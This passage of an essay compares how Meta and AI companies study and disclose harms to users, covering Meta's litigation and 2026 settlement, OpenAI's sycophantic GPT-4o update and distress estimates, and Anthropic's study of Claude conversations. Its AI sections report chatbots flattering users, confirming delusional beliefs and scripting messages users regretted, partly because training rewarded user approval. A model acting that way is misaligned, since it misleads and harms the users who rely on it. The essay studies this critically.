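Meta's objection to the method has some merit. Participants in a deactivation study know they have given up Facebook, so the study cannot be blinded the way a drug trial can. Those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. A week is also short, so the results may reflect the novelty of a break more than its lasting effect.

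But these flaws are reasons to run a better study. The researchers could have first asked people what they expected, kept them off the site for longer, or checked whether those who had never heard the criticism also improved. Facebook could have foreseen the flaws before the study began, yet it evidently thought the study was worth doing. We would most like to know whether Facebook would have rejected the same method if people had felt worse without its product.

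Mercury's finding was not very surprising. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) had already reported small improvements in happiness, depression and anxiety among people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Scientists therefore lost less from Meta's silence about Mercury than from DuPont's silence about C8, and the silence mainly spared Meta the embarrassment of having reached the same result itself.

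In 2020 Meta also helped outside academics run a much larger deactivation study, covering more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users around that year's presidential election. The academics had the final say over what they published. Their results on emotional state, published in 2025, showed that it improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who deactivated Facebook and by 0.04 among those who deactivated Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

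This counts against the view that Meta hides whatever it learns about well-being. But the outside study was mostly about politics, and Meta may not have expected the rest of it to cause much trouble. The small average improvement is also consistent with serious harm to a few people. If one user in 20 improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average improvement would be 0.05 standard deviations.

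### What Meta's lawyers did to the research

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former Meta researchers who had studied users of its virtual-reality headsets, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. They and other whistleblowers alleged that the company responded to Haugen's 2021 leak by having its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto research on young people's safety.

Tech Oversight's *Google’s Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves* reports allegations that Meta staff were told to use attorney-client privilege to conceal sensitive research and to avoid words such as "illegal". When a teenager told researchers that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten, managers allegedly ordered the record deleted. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies. Meta said that the whistleblowers had picked documents to support a false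 story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality since 2022, including work on young people's safety.

These allegations differ a lot in seriousness. A lawyer can reasonably tell a psychologist not to call something illegal, because psychologists are not qualified to judge that and the word would look terrible in court. No similar reason excuses deleting a report that adults are approaching a small child. The approval of 180 studies does not rebut a complaint about what lawyers removed from them.

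In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers about work on harm to teenagers. The District, which was also suing Meta, had sought the messages and said the lawyers had told researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. Williams held that the exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud applied. Meta called the messages routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

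The ruling decided what evidence the District could use, not whether Meta had defrauded anyone. But judges seldom apply this exception, and Williams's decision is better evidence than a whistleblower's word alone. It makes Meta look more like Brown and Williamson, whose lawyers planned to remove awkward studies from the files, than like Exxon, whose scientists were mostly free to publish.

The issue came up again in federal court in August 2026. At a hearing on a settlement with the states, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

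### Whether Instagram's safety tools work

Meta often answers criticism by listing its tools for protecting teenagers. Outsiders can test these tools, unlike Meta's internal research. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former leader of Meta's child safety work, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with several campaign groups and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre led by the computer scientists Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. The report used test accounts to try 47 of Instagram's safety tools.

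| Result of the test | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as Meta described | 8 | 17% |
| Worked, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Did not work, or no longer existed | 30 | 64% |

Meta said that the report misrepresented how the tools work and how families use them. The company said that teenagers with its protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

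The testers were not neutral. Béjar had become a prominent critic of Meta, and in 2021 the company had suspended Edelson's and McCoy's Facebook accounts in a dispute over their research on political advertising. The count also gives every tool equal weight, and some of the missing tools may have had replacements. Still, anyone can open a test account and repeat the work, whereas Meta's figures on how teenagers fared depend on data that only Meta has.

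Meta's own documents give the testers some support, at least on tools that limit time. One document the federal court cites suggests that features such as Quiet Mode and Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". Another describes the tools as part of a "public affairs strategy" and credits them with a growing sense among parents that Instagram was on their side. The judge thought such documents supported the states' theory that the time limits were a "public relations stunt". A tool that pleases parents can also help their children, but it is harder to defend a tool that the company's own staff thought did not work.

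Meta and Béjar also disagree about how to measure harm. Meta reports prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, and Zuckerberg has called this reporting a "model". Béjar prefers to ask users what happened to them. In a 2021 Instagram survey, about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week.

Both kinds of figure can be accurate at once. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, and a teenager looks at 300 posts a day. The prevalence is 0.05%, but the teenager sees about one such post every week. Prevalence also leaves out private messages and anything unpleasant that the rules allow. A company that reports only prevalence will look much safer than one that reports what its users say, even if their products are identical.

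### What the states put before the court

By 2026, 29 states had a joint case against Meta in federal court in Oakland, California. The states said Meta had designed features it knew were harmful to young users and had misled the public about them. American law gives websites broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had narrowed the claims about design to a few features, such as filters that alter a person's appearance and tools for limiting time spent on the apps.

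Meta asked the judge to reject the main claims without a trial, and in June 2026 she refused. At that stage, an American judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the request and decide only whether a reasonable jury could agree with that side. Her order is therefore a good guide to what Meta's files contain, but it does not establish what Meta did.

In the files, a 2019 study of teenagers' well-being reported that "addiction is common on IG", especially among older girls. Another presentation said that teenagers had "an addicts' narrative" about Instagram and wished they could spend less time caring about it. One employee wrote that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to keep people using it.

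Meta's executives had publicly denied that its products were addictive. Meta argued that these denials could not be false, because the standard manuals of mental disorders do not list social media addiction. Philip Morris had similarly defended itself with a definition of addiction that cigarettes did not meet. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Meta's executives had spoken in general terms, without mentioning any diagnosis, and that a reasonable listener could take them to mean that the apps did not make teenagers use them compulsively.

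Meta also argued that what some employees believed did not show what its executives knew. This is a serious point, since alarming results often fail to reach the top of a company. But in 2019 somebody sent Zuckerberg statistics on problematic use and copied in Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. In 2021 Mosseri told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." In a later deposition, lawyers asked Zuckerberg whether Meta knew that problematic use was "a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users", and he answered yes.

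So Meta's researchers had a working way to get bad news to the company's leaders, which DuPont's researchers may have lacked in the case of C8. That makes Meta's research look more sincere and its public statements look worse.

The files also show that people at Meta had other reasons to study teenagers. A 2023 presentation called problematic use "a driver of churn", meaning a reason customers leave. Of the teenagers surveyed, 56% said they had difficulty managing their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This research would be just as useful to a company that wanted only to keep its users as to one that worried about them. Another document, on adolescent biology, noted that teenagers are sensitive to the pleasant effects of dopamine and added, "This presents opportunities for us." Research on teenagers' weaknesses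 can help a company protect them or exploit them, and that author was thinking about product strategy.

Meta's lawyers also argued that 62 of the statements the states objected to were either "puffery", the legal term for claims too vague for anyone to rely on, or mere aspirations. Gonzalez Rogers declined to sort through them because neither side had given her a full list. A company is entitled to make this argument, but it can hardly expect the public to give its expressions of care about safety more weight than its own lawyers do.

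### The verdicts and the settlement

By then, juries had decided two other cases. On March 25, 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing platforms harmful to young people. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August a court there ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to young people.

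The Los Angeles award is tiny for companies of this size, but about 5,700 similar cases were pending in California's state and federal courts. At $6 million each, they would cost about $34 billion. The real total would surely be lower, since many plaintiffs would lose or settle for less, but the possible cost helps explain why Meta might want to settle.

The states' trial opened on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Béjar testified in the first days. On August 26 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal in a final judgment the same day, according to *Meta settlement with US states over addictive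 algorithms gets judge's approval* (MLex, 2026).

Because the case ended this way, no jury decided whether Meta had deceived anyone in these states. News From The States reports that Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, alleged that Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful".

A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta (2026) announced that it would pay about $12.7 billion of this over ten years regardless, and the rest only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms and make matching payments. The guaranteed part is about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly three days of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

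| Term for users under 18 | From the start | If TikTok and YouTube join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these two terms last | Five years | Ten years |
| What Meta pays | About $12.7 billion | About $5.3 billion more |

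The stricter daily limit is less strict than it sounds, because private messages don't count towards it and a teenager who divides the time equally between Facebook and Instagram would still get two hours. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour.

Meta says it needs its rivals to join because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is probably true, and a concerned company would worry about it. A company that mainly feared losing customers would also say it, much as DuPont preferred a treaty on CFCs that bound its foreign competitors. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned critic, told Bansal and Hendrix that she agreed an industry-wide standard was necessary, but thought it worth asking "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

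Meta could have made most of these changes years earlier. It did make some, including Teen Accounts, which it introduced in 2024 and which turned on protections automatically. But the states had already sued by then, so Meta made even that change under pressure.

The terms are also imperfect remedies. They require Meta to hide likes from teenagers by default, although Instagram's test had found that hiding them made no difference to well-being. They don't address infinite scroll, the endless feed that many critics consider more important. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports another complaint, that the states won concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them.

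### Who will check Meta, and what they may see

*Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that whistleblowers and others regard an independent auditor as a key part of the deal, and one that New Mexico could not get. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must agree on the choice of auditor. The auditor may interview staff and examine systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

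This is far more access than outsiders have had before, but JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor can see only material that is not privileged. If Meta's lawyers used privilege to hide research, as the whistleblowers allege, they could also use it to hide research from the auditor. The states could challenge a claim of privilege over a document in court, as the District of Columbia did, but they would first have to suspect that the document existed.

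JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the auditor's findings. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data and judge how safe the apps are. Meta's compliance also comes up for review only once a year for five years, although most of the terms last ten.

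Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the deal. Even so, it is much stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, because a judge can punish Meta for breaking a court order.

The auditor's job is to check whether Meta does what it promised, not whether teenagers are better off. Béjar wanted the settlement to go further. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "must be independently measured" and should reflect what young people experience.

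A planned research foundation might do some of that. Meta says the foundation will be independent and will study teenagers' well-being, using data from users who have consented to share it. Consent protects privacy but can distort the results. Suppose Instagram makes 20% of teenagers feel worse, and they are half as likely as the others to share their data. Only 11% of the teenagers in the foundation's sample would then be ones Instagram makes feel worse. The foundation could correct for this if it knew enough about the people who refused, but it might not.

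The tobacco companies called their research committee independent too. The independence of Meta's research also depends largely on who chooses the questions and whether Meta can delay a paper, and Meta explained neither in its announcement.

### Whether the cases teach companies not to look

After the verdicts of March 2026, CNBC reported an argument that the cases would discourage companies from studying the harm they do. Meta hired social scientists who found problems, and plaintiffs' lawyers read their findings aloud in court. A rival that had never asked its users how they felt would have had no documents like these to hand over. Wagner makes the same point about chemical makers.

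The usual reply is that Meta got into trouble for withholding its findings rather than for doing the research. If Mosseri had told Congress that a company study found addiction was common among teenage users, nobody could have called his answer deceptive. The employee's comparison with tobacco would also have made no sense if Meta had published the result of Project Mercury.

The strength of this reply depends on the legal claim. By Meta's count, the plaintiffs had to show some form of knowledge to prove deception in 13 of the states. Internal research is the most natural proof of knowledge, so a company that had made the same denials without doing any research would have been safer from that claim. Ignorance is a weaker defence against a negligence claim, like the one in Los Angeles, because negligence can cover what a company should have known. The states' claim that Meta's design was unfair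 rested partly on outside experts, who could have given their opinions even if Meta had done no research.

Publishing a finding of harm doesn't remove the risk either, because it shows that the company could foresee the harm, and a jury will expect the company to do something about it. If the repair is cheap, the company can make it and will probably be safer for having done the research. If the harm comes from what makes the product profitable, such as a feed that people find hard to stop reading, a company that publishes the finding must either give up revenue or explain later why it didn't. The argument that liability discourages research is strongest for these harms, which are the ones the public most needs to know about.

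Meta's conduct after Haugen's leak suggests that companies may change how they do research more than whether they do it. Meta said it kept approving dozens of studies. If the whistleblowers are right, it also gave its lawyers more say over what the studies contained, as a firm would if it still wanted the knowledge but feared what the documents could reveal. Outside researchers would notice little change, except that the company published fewer unflattering results.

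Meta itself, however, can't stop looking, because in the settlement it promised to evaluate regularly how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences on its apps. Other companies have made no such promise to a court. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. Those developers could respond by studying the problem early or by avoiding any written record of it. Good outside research would make the second choice less attractive, because plaintiffs could then prove the harm without the company's files, and the company would be the only party in court that had not studied it.

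## What AI companies publish about harm to their users

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published research on how their chatbots affect the people who use them, although each company chose most of the questions and kept the data. Google, Meta and xAI also run chatbots with very large audiences but seem to have published much less about users who become distressed or dependent. Lawyers and journalists can quote only figures that exist, so the companies that publish least may also attract the least criticism for what they know.

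### ChatGPT and its users' emotions

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of real ChatGPT use and a month-long experiment, both of which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in spring 2025.

For the usage analysis, software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states, so no employee had to read them. The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected a voice to provoke more emotion than text. They compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day. Even among power users, most rarely showed these signs, but a few showed some of them in more than half of their conversations.

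In the experiment, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and told some of them what kind of topic to discuss. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less than the others.

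These results don't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely. Everyone in the experiment used it, so there was no comparison group. Meta had asked a riskier question in its abandoned Project Mercury, which included people who stopped using the product. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment also chose how long to continue after their five minutes, and lonely people may have wanted to talk for longer. About 60% of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish the experiment.

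The researchers were also careful to register their questions in advance, and OpenAI published the instructions it gave the software. MIT's researchers wrote their own full report on the experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

Among the tenth of participants with the heaviest use, the most common setting was the engaging voice with no set topic. A company could use that finding to make the voice either less or more absorbing.

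### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, a few weeks after this research came out, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

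OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the new score probably weakened the training that had limited flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

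OpenAI also admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its process for approving releases. In April 2025 it had a serious research programme on how people become attached to ChatGPT, but no reliable way to act on the findings when deciding whether to release a new version to hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. It deserves some credit for disclosing that testers had raised doubts, because outsiders could not easily have learned this, although users could see the flattery for themselves. Criticism may have helped prompt the disclosure, since the software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had called OpenAI's earlier explanation "relatively thin". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher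 at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against OpenAI's own written standard for its models.

### Counting users in distress

In October 2025, two months after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, the company published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

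All these figures are rough. OpenAI warned that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches four of them and wrongly flags three others would report 7 in 10,000, which is OpenAI's published 0.07%. That estimate would be 40% too high, and three of the seven people counted would not have those signs. The true figure could also be higher than the estimate, because people in trouble don't always say so.

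The improvement that OpenAI reported also depends on who judges it. The company estimated from live conversations that substandard replies fell by 65% to 80% compared with an August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones than GPT-4o, an older model, had given, so the two results have different baselines. The clinicians agreed with one another about what makes a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

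Besides updating the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent sensitive conversations to safer models. It also added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. This fixed much of the weakness the April update had exposed, but it came only after a death and a lawsuit.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It gave no new estimate of how many users were in distress, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the October rate had risen or fallen. ChatGPT then had more than 900 million weekly users. At the October rate, about 1.35 million of them would have shown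 explicit signs of suicidal planning.

Much of the February update was about litigation. A court had just combined several mental health cases against OpenAI in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against publishing new numbers, or its researchers may not yet have trusted their method enough. A regular series of estimates would be better evidence of concern than a single one, because the company would have to keep publishing even if the numbers got worse.

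### What Anthropic has studied

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a Societal Impacts team that studies how AI affects people. In 2026 the company moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, along with its economists and the staff who test models for dangerous abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder, runs the institute, and Anthropic promised to report "candidly" on what it learns. At the same time, the company announced that it would expand its public policy staff, under a different head. A sceptic might conclude that the research exists partly to give the policy staff material, though a company that wanted to warn governments would also need both research and policy staff.

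Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations. It classed 2.9% of them as emotional, such as requests for counselling or advice about relationships. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the total. People's language became slightly more positive over a conversation, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative feelings.

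That result was reassuring, but Anthropic did not examine the most worrying cases, such as delusions, conspiracy theories and extreme use. It also did not follow individual users, so it couldn't measure dependence. People tend to describe a problem first and discuss solutions later, so they may sound more cheerful by the end whatever Claude tells them. Anthropic pointed out all of these limits itself. It also began working with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support.

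The percentage depends heavily on the definition. According to the University of Michigan, a later Anthropic study of a million conversations found that users asked for personal advice in about 6% of them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the harm that the 2025 study had left out. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", a risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A version of Claude rated each conversation, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases.

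| Risk to the user | What Claude typically did | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Confirmed speculative or delusional claims | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Borrowed value judgments | Declared a partner "toxic" or told the user what to prioritise | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | Wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which some users sent | 1 in 6,000 |

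These rates are per conversation, whereas OpenAI counts users per week. If everyone had ten conversations a week and no one had more than one severe case, 1 in 1,300 conversations would mean 1 in 130 users. If the severe cases came from a few people who returned every day, far fewer users would be affected. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth.

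Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. When people seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, their ratings fell below average, and some wrote that they regretted what they had sent. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations well. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may therefore reward the harm, much as OpenAI did in April 2025.

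A chatbot company has little commercial reason to fix a harm that its customers enjoy, so this finding is a better test than most of whether the company cares. Anthropic published it even though no outsider could have measured these rates, and reported that the problem seemed to be growing. In the earlier economic model, an unconcerned company would volunteer such a result only if it expected enough admiration for doing so. Anthropic may well expect more admiration than its rivals would, because it presents itself as the careful AI company.

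Anthropic's response to the study is less clear. It listed steps that "we and others can take", such as watching for patterns across a user's conversations, but did not commit to any of them. The Societal Impacts team says on its web page that its findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour (Anthropic), but does not link any change to this study. For now, the study is good evidence that Anthropic is candid, but weaker evidence that it will give up revenue.

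Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether using AI can harm learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. On a later quiz about the library, taken without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others.

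Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were more curious.

The result was awkward for Anthropic, which sells coding tools, though slightly less so because the assistant in the experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of Claude. Anthropic announced no change to its products in response, but it mentioned learning modes that it and OpenAI already offered.

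### Which results outsiders could check

The table compares when these studies appeared, whether anyone else could repeat them, and what the company did afterwards.

| Study | Public pressure at the time | Could outsiders repeat it? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and emotions, spring 2025 | General worry about chatbots, but before the Raine lawsuit | The experiment, yes; the usage analysis, no | Made emotional reliance a standard test that October |
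| The flattering update, May 2025 | After public criticism | No, since OpenAI withdrew the model | Promised new tests and stricter approval |
| Claude and emotions, June 2025 | General worry about chatbots | Only the method | Began working with a crisis support organisation |
| ChatGPT users in distress, October 2025 | After the Raine lawsuit | No | Updated the model and expanded crisis support |
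| Disempowerment, January 2026 | General worry about chatbots | Only the method | Announced no specific change |
| Programmers' skills, January 2026 | Little | Yes | Pointed to existing learning modes |
| ChatGPT mental health update, February 2026 | Many lawsuits pending | It contained no figures to check | Announced trusted contacts and longer tests |

The programming experiment is the easiest to repeat. Shen and Tamkin paid participants $150 each, so another team could run it for about $7,800 in fees, and they published their notes on how each participant worked. But it has the least to do with vulnerable users, and the studies about those users are based on conversations that only the companies can search.

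In spring 2026, Anthropic tried to loosen that control by letting teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. The researchers saw only totals and categories. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but under the contracts the teams could publish results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers why.

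This is much better than the tobacco industry's arrangement, in which company lawyers chose sensitive projects. Anthropic could still use "accuracy" or "confidentiality" as an excuse to block a paper, although it reports no such case. The teams studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. An outside study of suicidal or delusional users would be a harder test of Anthropic's openness.

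### How plaintiffs use OpenAI's research

Lawyers suing OpenAI treat its measurements as proof of what it knew. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. His family alleges in the *First Amended Complaint* that his decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's "own systems tracked but never stopped".

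OpenAI's software automatically flagged one boy's messages, though that doesn't mean any employee read them. Meta's surveys covered groups of anonymous users. A company's failure to act is harder to defend when it can detect that a particular teenager is in danger than when it knows only that some teenagers are.

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after trying to end his life during a manic episode. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions even though he had told it about his diagnosis. According to Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, OpenAI's "own internal research demonstrated the risks of increased loneliness and isolation". If this refers to the study with MIT, that paper was public, and "demonstrated" is too strong because everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Tech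 Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week.

Florida is using OpenAI's public reassurances against it in a lawsuit. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by "Not so." The state alleges that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT" (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*), and its ten claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state's attorney general said the company had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (Daily Herald).

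Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims echo those against Meta. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI's account of the flattering update gives some support to the first part of that argument. In it, OpenAI explains how a reward for pleasing users went wrong, but also says that it did not intend the result and reversed the update within days.

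OpenAI disputes the allegations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objected that the Raine complaint quoted selected parts of the conversations without necessary context, and said its reply to the complaint included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. Responding to the eight states, it said it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August.

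The complaint about selective quotation is reasonable, and Meta made it too. But a chatbot's users usually have their own copy of what it told them. A family can often open a ChatGPT account and read every reply, whereas smokers could not read Philip Morris's files and a teenager on Instagram had no record of why the app showed a particular post. An AI company that stopped studying its users would still face that evidence, so it should benefit less from not knowing about harms than chemical makers did. The company's own research mainly affects whether a court thinks it knew that the same thing was happening to other users.

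### Announcing danger where tobacco companies denied it

The heads of AI companies have warned that their technology could kill everyone, whereas tobacco companies denied that smoking was harmful. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings serve the same purpose as the denials. Tobacco executives called for more research so that governments would wait, and on this view AI executives talk about future catastrophes so that governments neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms.

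Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the law.

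This shows that the warnings were useful to the companies, but not that the companies gave them for that reason. The case against the tobacco industry rests on private papers in which executives discussed their strategy, and Kayser-Bril has no such papers from AI companies. He thinks a secret agreement is unlikely, and suggests that executives noticed how well the message worked. Some people who gave the same warnings had no AI company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the danger.

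The studies of ChatGPT and Claude users also count against the theory, since a company that wanted to distract people from present harm would be unlikely to publish an estimate of how many of its users are suicidal. Some dangers that sounded remote in 2023 are also now the subject of lawsuits. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes a complaint about hacking by AI alongside complaints about harm to children.

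Some people also suspect that established companies want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound, since a rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

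Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California and New York largely have. The largest companies, including the one that asked for the rule, then bear most of the cost. A threshold may still discourage a challenger from growing past it, so Sacks's objection is stronger against some proposals than others.

A specific warning is also riskier for a company in court than a general one, because a plaintiff's lawyer can cite a count of suicidal users to a jury but gains nothing from a statement that AI could end civilisation.

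### What 75 company documents have in common

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how AI companies write about safety. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and kept 25 relevant documents from each. They labelled passages by subject and style of argument. They had collected all the documents by July 2025, so the study does not cover OpenAI's estimates of users in distress or Anthropic's 2026 studies.

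De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society. Their documents were much vaguer about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm that has already happened. The companies also described safety as a never-ending process, which is probably true of a fast-changing technology but makes it hard to say that a company has failed.

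The companies asked for limited regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to change liability law only after "thorough research" had shown that existing law had failed. Tobacco companies made a similar call for more research, but into the harm from smoking rather than the law.

The documents don't fit Kayser-Bril's theory neatly, because they discuss bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe. They also can't reveal motives, since a sincere company would say that safety is a shared responsibility too. De and colleagues began from the view that companies use language to exercise power, and they offer an interpretation without comparing the documents to similar ones from universities or charities. Their most useful finding is the gap about accountability, because a company that meant to accept the consequences of its mistakes could easily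 say so.

### What the companies ask lawmakers for

Lobbying is a better test than a safety page, because it can change what a company has to do. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to regulate AI. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from the developers of the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. That position is respectable, but no such federal law was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rule.

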